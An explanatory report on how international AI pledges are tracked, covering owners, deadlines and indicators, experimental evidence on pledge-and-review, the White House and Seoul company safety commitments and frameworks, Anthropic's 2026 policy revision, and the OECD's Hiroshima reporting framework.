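# Tracking international AI pledges: owners, deadlines, indicators and the evidence on delivery

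## What it means to track a pledge, and how to tell whether it works

Since 2023 governments have met at AI summits in Britain, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and each summit has ended with a joint declaration or statement of what the participants intend to do. AI companies have also made promises, both at the summits and to individual governments. Nearly all of these are pledges, meaning public, voluntary promises of future action that no court can enforce. Pledge tracking is the practice of following such promises after the meeting and recording in public whether anyone carried them out. Its advocates usually want each pledge to have a named owner, a deadline and an indicator of whether the owner has kept it, all agreed at signing. Much of the evidence on whether this changes what governments and companies do comes from older systems of pledging in fields such as climate, nutrition and nuclear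 security.

The New Delhi summit of February 2026 is a typical example of the problem. In the last paragraph of its declaration, which India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published, the endorsers "look forward to continued cooperation for translating these aspirations into concrete actions". Ninety countries endorsed the text, including the United States and China, along with the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. It would be hard to check in 2028 whether they had kept their word. The subject of the sentence is "we", meaning all 92 endorsers, so there is no particular ministry to ask. The sentence also has no deadline. A "concrete action" could be a law, a workshop or a web page, and the "aspirations" range from energy use to reskilling workers. Read literally, the sentence commits the endorsers only to looking forward to cooperation. Much of the declaration is similar. Six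 times the participants "take note of" a voluntary charter, platform, playbook or the like, which requires nothing more of them after they sign.

The vagueness probably has its uses. A sharper sentence might well have lost some of those 92 names.

### Owner, deadline, indicator, reviewer, tracker

Here is an invented pledge for comparison: "By 31 December 2027 the Ministry of Labour will train 1,000 civil servants to buy and use AI systems, and will publish the number who pass the course."

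The ministry is the owner, the named body answerable for the pledge, though it need not do all the work itself. Naming an owner is meant to counter what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to do less because others might act instead. The deadline is the date by which the owner must have fulfilled the pledge or a stated part of it. Until then, the owner can always say the work is in progress. Afterwards, it has to show the work, admit a failure or ask publicly for more time. A deadline also helps the officials in charge argue for money in this year's budget.

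An indicator is an observable fact, fixed in advance, that shows whether the owner has carried out the pledge. Here, it is the number of people who pass. A pledger who picks the measure afterwards can pick a flattering one. Even governments that intend to plan evaluations in advance may not do so. *Policy Surveillance*, Aldy's chapter on how governments report on climate and other policies, describes an American drive from 2011 to evaluate existing regulations. One department said it would build evaluation into new rules from the earliest stage, and others showed interest in experimental designs. But none of the significant regulations that agencies issued in the first three years included a plan for later evaluation.

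Managers use a similar checklist called SMART: specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. In George Doran's original 1981 version, the A stood for "assignable", meaning that someone is responsible for the goal. The common modern wording drops this requirement, so a pledge can meet all five criteria without having an owner.

Somebody must then judge the status of the pledge. This reviewer may be the pledger, its peers or an independent body, and the choice affects how far anyone should believe the verdict. Aldy contrasts the American agencies, which chose which of their own rules to examine, with the International Monetary Fund, whose permanent staff visit a country, write a report on its economy and submit it to a board of 24 directors representing the member states. The IMF's arrangement is more credible, but it needs permanent staff, which the AI summits don't have. *Domestic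 frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a paper on possible institutions for governing AI, points out that each host government provides the secretariat for its own summit, and proposes a permanent one that could follow up with companies between meetings. Organisations outside government can also run a tracker, meaning a public record of pledges and their status with the evidence for each. In *Building Momentum*, the non-profit Partnership on AI has promised one for the summit series.

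### How tracking could raise delivery

The most familiar way tracking can help get pledges kept is through reputation. A public record lets other governments, journalists and customers see when a pledge has been broken, and the prospect of embarrassment may be enough to prevent that. This works only if these audiences read the tracker and the pledger cares what they think.

A tracker's second audience is domestic. In *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*, Creamer and Simmons study the reports that states submit to the UN's Committee Against Torture. They theorize that these reports give domestic groups information they can use to press for better compliance. On this view, a tracker matters more because an opposition member or campaign group can quote it in a budget debate than because of what foreign diplomats think of it.

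Reporting may also change the bureaucracy that does it. An official has to collect the figures, including from other departments, and if this happens every year the department may start to organise itself to have them ready. In *The Proof is in the Process*, Creamer and Simmons list the socialisation of elites, and learning and capacity building, among the ways self-reporting can improve human rights, along with domestic mobilisation and the development of law. Aldy writes that regular reporting helps to build a "culture" of review. Governments can also learn from reviews of what other countries' policies achieved. Aldy's example is a 2011 IMF report, which found that Iran's steep rise in fuel prices had cut emissions as well as subsidies.

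Reassurance matters when keeping a pledge is a burden but the benefit goes to everyone. A government may accept the burden if others do too, and verified reports show whether they are. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, found a similar pattern among 195 German students. The students played in groups of five and could pay into a common pot to lower the risk of a loss that would hit them all. Those who expected more from their partners generally paid in more, although some who expected a lot gave little.

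The strongest evidence that monitoring progress helps in meeting goals comes from psychology. Harkin, Webb and colleagues (2016), in *Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?*, pooled 138 randomised studies with 19,951 participants, some of whom were prompted to monitor their progress towards a goal. The prompts raised attainment by 0.40 standard deviations on average, and by more when people made the results public or wrote them down. This is encouraging for pledge trackers, but the participants were individuals with goals such as losing weight or controlling blood sugar, so the result may not apply to ministries. Monitoring also did not always help. In one trial that Harkin and colleagues cite, people who carried a meter to monitor their sun exposure stayed out longer and burned more than people without one.

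### How it could backfire

A pledger who expects a public grade can improve it by doing more or by promising less, and promising less is easier. Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim (2025), in *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment*, built a game in which players could do either. They put 371 participants from the National University of Singapore into groups of three. In each of 18 rounds, every player chose to produce between 0 and 40 units. Production earned money, but a higher group total raised the chance that a "disaster" would wipe out a player's earnings for the round. The best level for the group was 19.2 units each, while a purely self-interested player would produce 25.8.

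The first three rounds recorded what players did without an agreement. Players in some groups then made pledges to limit production, voted on them and chose individually whether to join. Some of these groups also faced fines for exceeding a pledge, and in some, players rated one another for reputation points and the winner had a tree planted in their name.

| Rules after round 3 | Joined | Pledged below own earlier output | Kept the pledge | Average output |
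|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | – | – | – | 23.5 |
| Pledges | 85% | 33.1% | 90% | 23.6 |
| Pledges and peer rating | 89% | 16.3% | 94% | 23.5 |
| Pledges and fines | 80% | 18.7% | 98% | 24.0 |
| Pledges, fines and peer rating | 67% | 13.1% | 96% | 23.6 |

Players kept their pledges at least 90% of the time, but output did not change. Most had pledged nothing stricter than what they were already doing. Peer rating was associated with a drop in the share of ambitious pledges from 33.1% to 16.3%, and where there were no fines, players who made unambitious pledges received more reputation points. Adding fines to peer rating was associated with a drop in joining from 89% to 67%, the laboratory equivalent of refusing to sign. Neither drop remains statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so both should be treated as possible risks rather than established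 effects. The lack of any effect on output is the more solid result.

In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, by contrast, students who could grade one another on the German school scale set higher group targets and made higher pledges than students who could not. The rules may explain the difference. The German groups began by choosing a common target and played for money only once, while the Singapore players made new pledges every three rounds and had time to learn the consequences of pledging. Even in the German game, players who had pledged a lot got worse grades at the end, because they often fell short. Repeated over a series of summits, that experience would teach participants to pledge more cautiously.

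Box-ticking, or meeting an indicator without serving its purpose, is a subtler failure. The Ministry of Labour in the invented pledge, for example, could issue its 1,000 certificates after an hour of video. Reporting also takes staff time, which small governments lack. Aldy records that fewer than a quarter of developing countries had submitted their first two-yearly climate report by December 2016, when the second was due. Sending a long questionnaire to a ministry of twelve people may take time away from the work being tracked, and the answers will become less detailed with each further questionnaire.

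### Four different successes

People who say that tracking "works" may mean any of four things. They may mean that the pledge became clearer because it now has an owner and a date, or that the owner filed its reports. They may also mean that the owner did what it promised, which is delivery, or that the intended change happened, such as civil servants buying better AI systems.

Each can happen without the next. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* gives an example from company safety, where the easiest check is whether a company has published the policy it promised. Finding out whether its computer security met the level that the policy requires takes access to the company. The last step, from action to result, is harder still to check because results have many causes. A record of actions shows whether they were taken, but much less about why the result changed.

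Effects also tend to weaken between setting a target and acting on it. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, review clearly raised some targets but raised pledges somewhat less reliably. The largest increase in contributions was 19%, in groups that graded one another at the end, and it fell just short of conventional statistical significance.

### Why a high delivery rate proves little

Suppose ten governments at a summit each make the training pledge, and nine have trained their 1,000 people by the deadline. The delivery rate is 90%. But eight of the nine had paid for the courses before the summit and would have trained their people without the pledge. The added effect, the part of delivery that would not have happened otherwise, is therefore one government in ten. Even that government may have acted more because of the pledge itself than because anyone tracked it.

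States may comply with a treaty because it asks little of them, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They were responding to scholars who had noticed that states mostly obey their treaties and had concluded that enforcement hardly matters. They imagine a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent. The counts are about equal, so she decides that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras with less practice may have switched to easier music. States also choose their treaties, so high compliance may mean that they chose undemanding ones. To interpret compliance, one needs to know the depth of the agreement, which Downs and colleagues define as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

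Deeper promises also need more pressure behind them. In their worked model, two states start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to cut them. As the cut gets deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. If pledges behave like tariffs, a tracker whose only penalty is embarrassment might be enough for shallow promises but fail for deep ones, and its success with shallow promises would not reveal that weakness.

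Precision distorts the delivery rate in another way. Suppose ten other governments at the same summit promised to "strengthen AI skills in the public service" and trained 500 people each. A reviewer would have to mark all ten pledges as delivered. The vague group would score 100% with 5,000 people trained, while the precise group would score 90% with at least 9,000. Anyone who compares only delivery rates will conclude that setting numbers and dates does harm. The same caution applies when researchers compare promises with and without dates, as they have for the G20.

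A pledge's measured success rate also depends on how a reviewer counts governments that don't report. Suppose nine of ten governments trained their people, but only six of the nine published figures, and the tenth admitted that it missed the target. A reviewer who counts the three silent governments as failures reports a success rate of 60%. One who excludes them reports six of seven, or 86%, and one who assumes they delivered reports 90%. The last figure is correct here, but the reviewer has no way of knowing that. A reader can compare two trackers only if both state how many pledgers did not report and how the tracker counted them.

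### What a fair test would compare

All of this lacks a comparison with what would have happened without tracking. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that nobody will ever observe the emissions of a world in which countries had not negotiated the Paris Agreement on climate change. A test of tracking therefore needs a substitute for the missing comparison, and it has to separate the effect of making a pledge from the effect of having someone follow it up. That takes three groups of similar governments or companies: some that make no pledge, some that pledge and hear no more about it, and some that pledge and know that a tracker will report on them. The experiment in Singapore came close to this, since it included groups without agreements and recorded what each player did beforehand.

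The cleanest test outside the laboratory would be a lottery. A summit secretariat could take a hundred pledges of similar difficulty, randomly choose fifty to track publicly, and two years later have the same reviewer check all hundred with equal effort. Tracking produces evidence of delivery as well as pressure to deliver, so without equal effort the tracked pledges would look better delivered simply because someone had asked for the documents. If pledgers know about the lottery before they sign, the test must also count those who decline to sign and those who weaken their wording, because these are two of the main ways tracking can fail.

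Real pledging systems rarely allow such a clean comparison, so evaluators have to use weaker ones. They can compare a government's record before and after tracking began, but other things will have changed in the meantime. They can also compare governments that pledged with similar ones that did not, but those that volunteered are likely to be the keener ones. Comparing tracked and untracked pledges from the same summit is better, provided the organisers did not choose the easy ones to track.

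## Company safety pledges at the White House and in Seoul

AI companies made two sets of safety pledges within a year of each other. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight promises to the White House about how they would develop generative AI. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, where governments also made promises, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four others signed later. Ten companies made both pledges.

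The White House pledges had no deadline, indicator or reviewer. In Seoul, each company promised to publish a particular kind of document by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. That pledge had a deadline and a simple indicator, but still no reviewer.

### Turning eight promises into 30 questions

At the White House the companies promised to:

- test their models by attacking them, which the industry calls red-teaming
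- share information about risks
- protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy and run
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- mark AI-generated sound and images
- report what their models can and cannot do
- research risks to society
- apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change

They intended to keep these promises until regulation on the same subjects came into force. Nobody defined what keeping them would involve.

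*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines, after the fact, what counts as fulfilling each pledge. The researchers took 30 phrases from the text, between two and seven for each pledge, and turned each into a yes-or-no indicator, which made 480 judgements across 16 companies. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, excluding leaks and press reports. Two authors independently scored every indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each score, and the whole team settled disagreements.

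The indicator "Empower trust and safety teams" comes from the seventh pledge, in which companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", meaning the staff who deal with abuse of a product. Wang and colleagues required a company to identify such a team and to indicate in its documents that the team had adequate resources, the authority to address risks, or both. They went through each company's policies, technical reports and blog posts, and used an AI search tool to find more. Google and Inflection passed because they had built trust and safety assessments into the steps before a model's launch and had authorised their teams to use a full range of tools against malicious users. The other 14 companies scored zero, including OpenAI, which had the highest overall score.

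OpenAI satisfied 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83%, and Apple satisfied four, or 13%. The companies' mean score was 53%. Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff for evidence, whereas the others had had at least 15 months. Model-weight security scored lowest of the pledges, at 17%. That average includes a zero for the software company Palantir, but the detailed scores give Palantir full marks. Using that score would raise the average to 23%. The marking of AI-generated content scored highest, at 92%. However, half of the companies made no models that produce sound or images, and most of these got full marks without doing anything. The other half averaged 84%.

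### What a zero means

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence good enough to show that the company had kept its promise. The company may still have kept it. OpenAI's trust and safety team, for example, may have had ample money and authority that OpenAI never described publicly. Only the sixth pledge, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and companies have good reasons not to explain how they guard their model weights or monitor their staff. The low score for weight security may therefore reflect secrecy as much as neglect. Still, at least one company published enough to pass each of the three weight-security indicators, so some disclosure must be possible.

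A pass also needs to be interpreted with some caution. All 16 companies passed the indicator on joining a forum for sharing safety information because they all belonged to a consortium set up by the US government. Meta passed the indicator on protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues point out that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

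Using written indicators, the two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, or 76%. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the pledges' ambiguous wording. They call the level of agreement substantial, but two people answering at random would have agreed about half the time.

The scores also do not measure how much the pledges changed companies' behavior. The automated search covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, so it could pick up actions that companies took before they signed. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that this gap arose because the first group's ordinary business practices were closer to the pledges.

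They make three recommendations. First, a pledge should state precisely its goal and what evidence would show that a company has met it. Second, it should be targeted at a single company or at companies with the same role in the industry, because a promise to guard model weights means little from a company that hardly develops models. Third, the public should be able to verify whether it has been met. Companies could publish a report six months after signing on what they did for each pledge, which would help show whether the pledges had changed what they did.

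Someone independent would still need to check such reports. Salesforce, for example, counted its rewards for people who find security flaws towards the fourth pledge. But it had not specified that the scheme covered its AI systems, so Wang and colleagues gave it a zero.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

The Seoul text, which survives in full in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, is more exact. Each signer promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the Paris summit. A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable AI models. The signers also promised to:

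- assess risks before they deploy a model and, "as appropriate", before and during training
- set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable"
- explain how they will keep risks within those thresholds
- set out "explicit processes they intend to follow" if a model reaches a threshold
- in the extreme case, where nothing can keep the risk below the threshold, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all"
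- keep investing in their ability to do all this
- assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" inside the company
- be open about how they carry out the pledge, and explain what part, if any, outsiders play in checking it

A note to the text adds that "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached."

This is a much better pledge to track than "protecting children" because each company owns its own framework and anyone can look for the document on its website. But the British and South Korean governments, which announced the pledge, did not assign anyone to read what the companies published. The text also says that a company's approach "may evolve in the future" because the science is changing, provided that the company explains the change publicly.

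### Who published a framework

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists the frameworks publicly in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It had proposed policies of this kind in 2023. The table shows how the 20 signers had done by the end of 2025. An asterisk marks the four companies that joined after the summit.

| Status | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published before the Seoul pledge | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
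| Published later in 2024 | Magic\*, Naver |
| Published in early 2025, around the deadline | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia\*, xAI (as a draft) |
| Published a related document only | IBM, Samsung |
| Published no framework | 01.AI\*, Inflection AI, MiniMax\*, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Twelve of the 20 companies had published a framework. xAI replaced its draft with a finished version, but no more companies published a framework during the rest of 2025. Once the deadline had passed, it seems to have had no effect on the companies that had missed it.

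The count has barely changed since. The total was still 12 companies in March 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers seven of the signers and uses evidence up to 3 June, found that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) had still published no framework. Twelve of 20 is the best available figure for late 2026, though one of the six other companies without a framework may have published one since.

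Mistral came last in the index. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the company responded that the index's approach penalises open models like its own, which anyone can download and which let businesses choose their own safety controls. That complaint about the grading may be fair, but Mistral had already released open models when it signed in Seoul and promised a framework.

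The delivery rate is 60% for all 20 signers and 63% for the original 16. The rate for all signers rises to 70% if one counts IBM's summary of its existing governance practices and Samsung's framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts neither document and describes eight of the 20 companies, including all three Chinese ones, as having failed to honour the pledge. The precise indicator left only two of the 20 cases open to argument, a much smaller share than in the White House scoring.

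The 60% and 53% figures measure different things, so they are not evidence that the two pledges worked about equally well. The 60% is the share of companies that produced one document, while the 53% is an average over 30 activities, many of which companies had no duty to report.

### Reading what they published

METR's list records whether a document exists, and METR warns that listing a framework does not endorse its substance. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, judged the same documents by their content. Nine days after the deadline, it announced grades for the original 16 signers. Anthropic got the highest, a B-minus, and six companies got an F. METR's list also shows six original signers without a proper framework, so the Fs probably went to them. The Midas Project found that ten of the 16, including Meta and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge, although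 METR lists both Meta and xAI as having published frameworks. It also found the risk thresholds vague across all the companies.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records which of nine elements each framework contains, without grading the frameworks. All 12 address accountability. Nine set thresholds based on what a model can do, nine give conditions for halting a model's release, and eight give conditions for halting its development. Only six, those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, give conditions for halting both. If the promise "not to develop or deploy" requires both, six of the 20 signers (30%) had kept that part of the pledge in their written policies.

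*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives the harshest assessment. It scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and a company that matched the best framework on every criterion would have scored 54%. These scores are weak evidence of whether companies kept the Seoul pledge, because the companies did not promise to meet the standards of those industries. They are more useful for showing where the frameworks let companies avoid acting. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like a pause, and it was unclear who had the final decision. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk. The other companies may each own a framework, but an outsider could not easily find out who inside the company is responsible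 for it.

| Reviewer | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Has the company published a framework? | 12 of 20 have |
| The Midas Project | Does it contain what the company promised in Seoul? | 10 of 16 fall short somewhere; best grade B-minus |
| Stelling and colleagues | How does it compare with practice in other high-risk industries? | Scores from 8% to 34% |
| Future of Life Institute | How good is it, in the view of seven experts? | Grades from B-minus to F for nine companies, two of them non-signers |

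A journalist could defensibly report from the first row that most companies kept their promise, and from the second that most broke it.

The four reviewers can say little about whether companies follow their frameworks day to day. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that this often remains unclear and recommends that companies hire outsiders to check. Anthropic and G42 had promised to do so. Otherwise, most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) lists several lapses from the first year of its framework. For example, it had promised to evaluate its models every three months but finished one round three days late. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests. If it had promised only to evaluate models "regularly",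 the delay would not have counted as a lapse. The longer interval also shows how easily a company can change the deadline for its own pledge.

### When a company rewrites its pledge

Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped an earlier promise. The company had described the policy, the first of its kind in September 2023, as a public promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if the safeguards were not ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from a more ambitious list of measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally.

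Its main stated reason is that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Futurism reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone".

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in the post announcing the change. One was that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended. The signers in Seoul had agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model had breached a threshold, but Anthropic,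 one of the companies with the most experience of trying, had found that it sometimes wasn't. Anthropic also complained of slow government action and argued that no company could meet some of the later security requirements alone.

Many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken a promise, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use its example as an excuse. They also argue that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have pushed others to act, and that a report admitting a high risk while justifying the release would not have the same effect.

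However, the old promise was weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund point to a footnote that allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. They fault the company for letting people believe that the promise was binding. They also report Anthropic's argument that the old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause. On balance, they prefer an honest retreat to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept.

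In place of the pause, Anthropic promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also publishes a list of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments", and grades its own progress on them. In April 2026 it announced that it had met two of these goals by launching ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention.

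These promises are easier to track than the old one, because anyone can check whether a risk report has appeared on time. They also demand much less. A promise to publish a report is not deep in Downs and colleagues' sense, whereas a promise to stop developing a valuable product is, because it could require the company to act sharply against its commercial interest. A tracker that scored pledges only on dates and indicators would have recorded the change as an improvement.

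Whether Anthropic also broke its Seoul pledge depends on how one reads the text, and the signers named nobody to settle the question. The company changed its approach and published its reasons, as the flexible clause requires. But the clause allows changes in how a company pursues the promised outcomes, and a reader could fairly object that abandoning a promise to halt goes beyond that.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios noted that several of the experts on the institute's panel share its concerns, so its grades may be stricter than another panel's. Stelling and colleagues had earlier found other promises that companies had weakened without clear justification, and complained that without a log of changes outsiders cannot easily tell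 a sensible update from a retreat. Anthropic does keep such a log. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic's policy had reached version 3.4 by late 2026, its fifth version of the year. Linking only to the current document would miss these changes, so a tracker also has to keep a dated copy of what each company originally promised.

### Did the deadline make companies publish?

The Seoul pledge cannot have caused three of the 12 frameworks, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had theirs. The summit's organisers knew this, since the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the announcement that closed the summit, said developers were to publish frameworks "Unless they have already done so". Anthropic believes its own example encouraged the other two companies, which would make competition the cause of their frameworks. Of the original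 16 signers, 13 had no framework when they signed, and seven of those later published one. The pledge can therefore account for at most seven frameworks among the original signers, and some of those seven companies might have published anyway.

The timing is the best evidence that the deadline mattered. Companies published three frameworks in the eight months before the pledge, two in the rest of 2024, seven in early 2025 and none in the rest of that year. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) also notes that companies announced over half of the frameworks in 2025. It is hard to think of another reason for so many to appear around one summit, and xAI's release of a draft looks like an attempt to meet the date. But the timing can show only that the deadline affected when companies published, since some may have already planned to publish later in the year.

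Companies that never signed the pledge allow a rough comparison. All 12 companies known to have published a framework had signed, while DeepSeek and Alibaba, which the Future of Life Institute also reviewed, had neither signed nor published. This difference may have more to do with where a company is based than with the pledge, since DeepSeek and Alibaba are both Chinese and the three Chinese companies that did sign had not published either.

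Companies also chose whether to sign, and some may have signed because they were ready to publish a safety framework. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the official page for the pledge, shows that the later signers were added on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. One of them, Magic, had published its framework in summer 2024.

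The deadline probably led several companies to publish their frameworks sooner, and may have prompted a few to write frameworks they otherwise would not have. The six original signers that published no proper framework faced few consequences for missing the deadline beyond a bad grade from a watchdog.

### From pledge to law

Legislation has since made it much harder to isolate the pledge's effect. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give a framework to the EU's AI Office. These developers' duties began in August 2025, but companies could anticipate them before the Paris summit. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. New York's RAISE Act and a similar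 Illinois law take effect at the start of 2027. The Illinois law will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

None of these duties to produce a framework applied yet in February 2025, so they cannot fully explain the frameworks that appeared then, but they do affect any later count. The Future of Life Institute found that five companies had published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. If Mistral publishes one in 2027, that will be poor evidence that the Seoul pledge worked. Mistral promised in Seoul to publish its framework, but it may already have given one to the AI Office without publishing it, since it has signed the EU code.

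The voluntary frameworks may have had their largest effect on legislation. Williams and Freund write that the frameworks served as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU, and Anthropic counts this as a success of its own policy. A company that never published a framework may now have to, partly because others did so voluntarily, and a delivery rate would not measure that effect.

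Legal force also changes companies' incentives when they write safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues report that California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. The more precise a promise is, the easier it is to show that the company has broken it, so lawyers have a reason to prefer "may consider" to "will". Anthropic now keeps a separate compliance framework for its legal obligations, which regulators can enforce. Its more ambitious safety goals are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary and which the company can revise at any time.

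## The G7 Hiroshima reporting framework for AI developers

The G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, asks developers of advanced AI to report how they follow its voluntary code of conduct. Developers have been able to file these reports since 2025, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, publishes them. Nobody collected reports from companies on their White House and Seoul pledges, so outsiders had to gather evidence from whatever the companies had published.

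The code came out of the Hiroshima AI Process, or HAIP, which the G7 launched at its summit in Japan in May 2023. In December 2023, G7 ministers adopted a package containing the code (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, 2026). It encourages developers to take 11 actions, which largely overlap with the White House promises and include testing for risks, reporting publicly and marking AI-generated content. According to the OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, the G7 then asked the OECD for ways of "monitoring the voluntary adoption" of the code. The OECD produced a questionnaire, piloted it in mid-2024 and launched it in February 2025.

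### What companies report and what the OECD checks

The 2025 questionnaire had 39 questions on seven themes:

- how an organisation identifies and evaluates risks
- how it manages those risks and keeps its systems secure
- what it publishes about its AI systems
- who governs risk inside the organisation, and how it handles incidents
- how it tells people that content comes from AI
- what research it supports on safety and risks to society
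- what it does for wider human interests, such as teaching people about AI

Only one question, on whether the organisation uses incident reports to identify risks, asked for a yes or no. The rest allowed free text of any length. Organisations that develop or use advanced AI can take part if they are based in an OECD country or another country that has joined the OECD's work on AI.

The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires an organisation to answer every question, attest that its answers are accurate and file again at least every 12 months. OECD staff check that the organisation is based in an eligible country, that no answer is blank and that the links work, but they do not check whether the answers are true. The OECD then publishes the report in full on its website.

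An organisation that commits to the code and files a report also gets its name and logo on an OECD web page. The OECD may remove an organisation that goes more than a year without reporting or is found to have acted contrary to its report. Removal for the second reason is the nearest thing to a penalty for breaking the code, but someone else would probably have to discover the contradiction because the OECD does not check the answers.

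### Who has filed

The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* announced the first 19 reports in spring 2025. The OECD's public list shows 25 reports for 2025 and 35 for 2026, up to 30 November. Sixteen of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 filed again in 2026, including a Korean preparatory school. The 19 newcomers in 2026 include RATP, which runs much of the public transport in Paris.

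Participation among large AI developers has been patchier:

| Developer | Filed in 2025 | Filed in 2026, by 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No |
| Cohere | No | Yes |
| Meta, Mistral AI, xAI | No | No |

Meta and Mistral both belonged to the task force that helped design the questionnaire. Of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul pledge, only five filed in 2026. No company from mainland China filed in either year, probably because of the eligibility rule.

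Some organisations also pledged in advance to file a report, and these pledges can be checked against a public list. At the first launch, the OECD (2025) named 13 companies that had pledged to file. All 13 filed that year, 12 of them by the end of April. When it launched a revised questionnaire in May 2026, the OECD (2026) named more than 50 organisations that had pledged to use it, but fewer than four in ten of them had filed by 30 November.

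Most of the drop seems to come from a change in who pledged. The 13 companies on the first list were all large, whereas the second list includes many small French firms. Ten of the original 13 filed again in 2026. The other three (Amazon, SoftBank and the Japanese AI company Preferred Networks) had renewed their pledges but had not yet filed.

The looser deadline may have contributed too. In 2025, reports for the first round were due in mid-April. In 2026, the OECD encouraged organisations to file by 1 September to be included in its next analysis, and it now says it will include reports that arrive by 15 January 2027. Some of the missing organisations may therefore still file. The OECD's own timetable has also overrun the 12-month rule. OpenAI's two reports appeared nearly 18 months apart, partly because the new questionnaire was not ready until late May.

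### What the reports contain

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* examined the first 20 reports. In announcing the results, the OECD (2025) wrote that leading developers "are taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. But the evidence came from the developers' own reports, which nobody had verified. These reports can show which practices companies say they use, such as red-teaming, but not how well or how often they carry them out.

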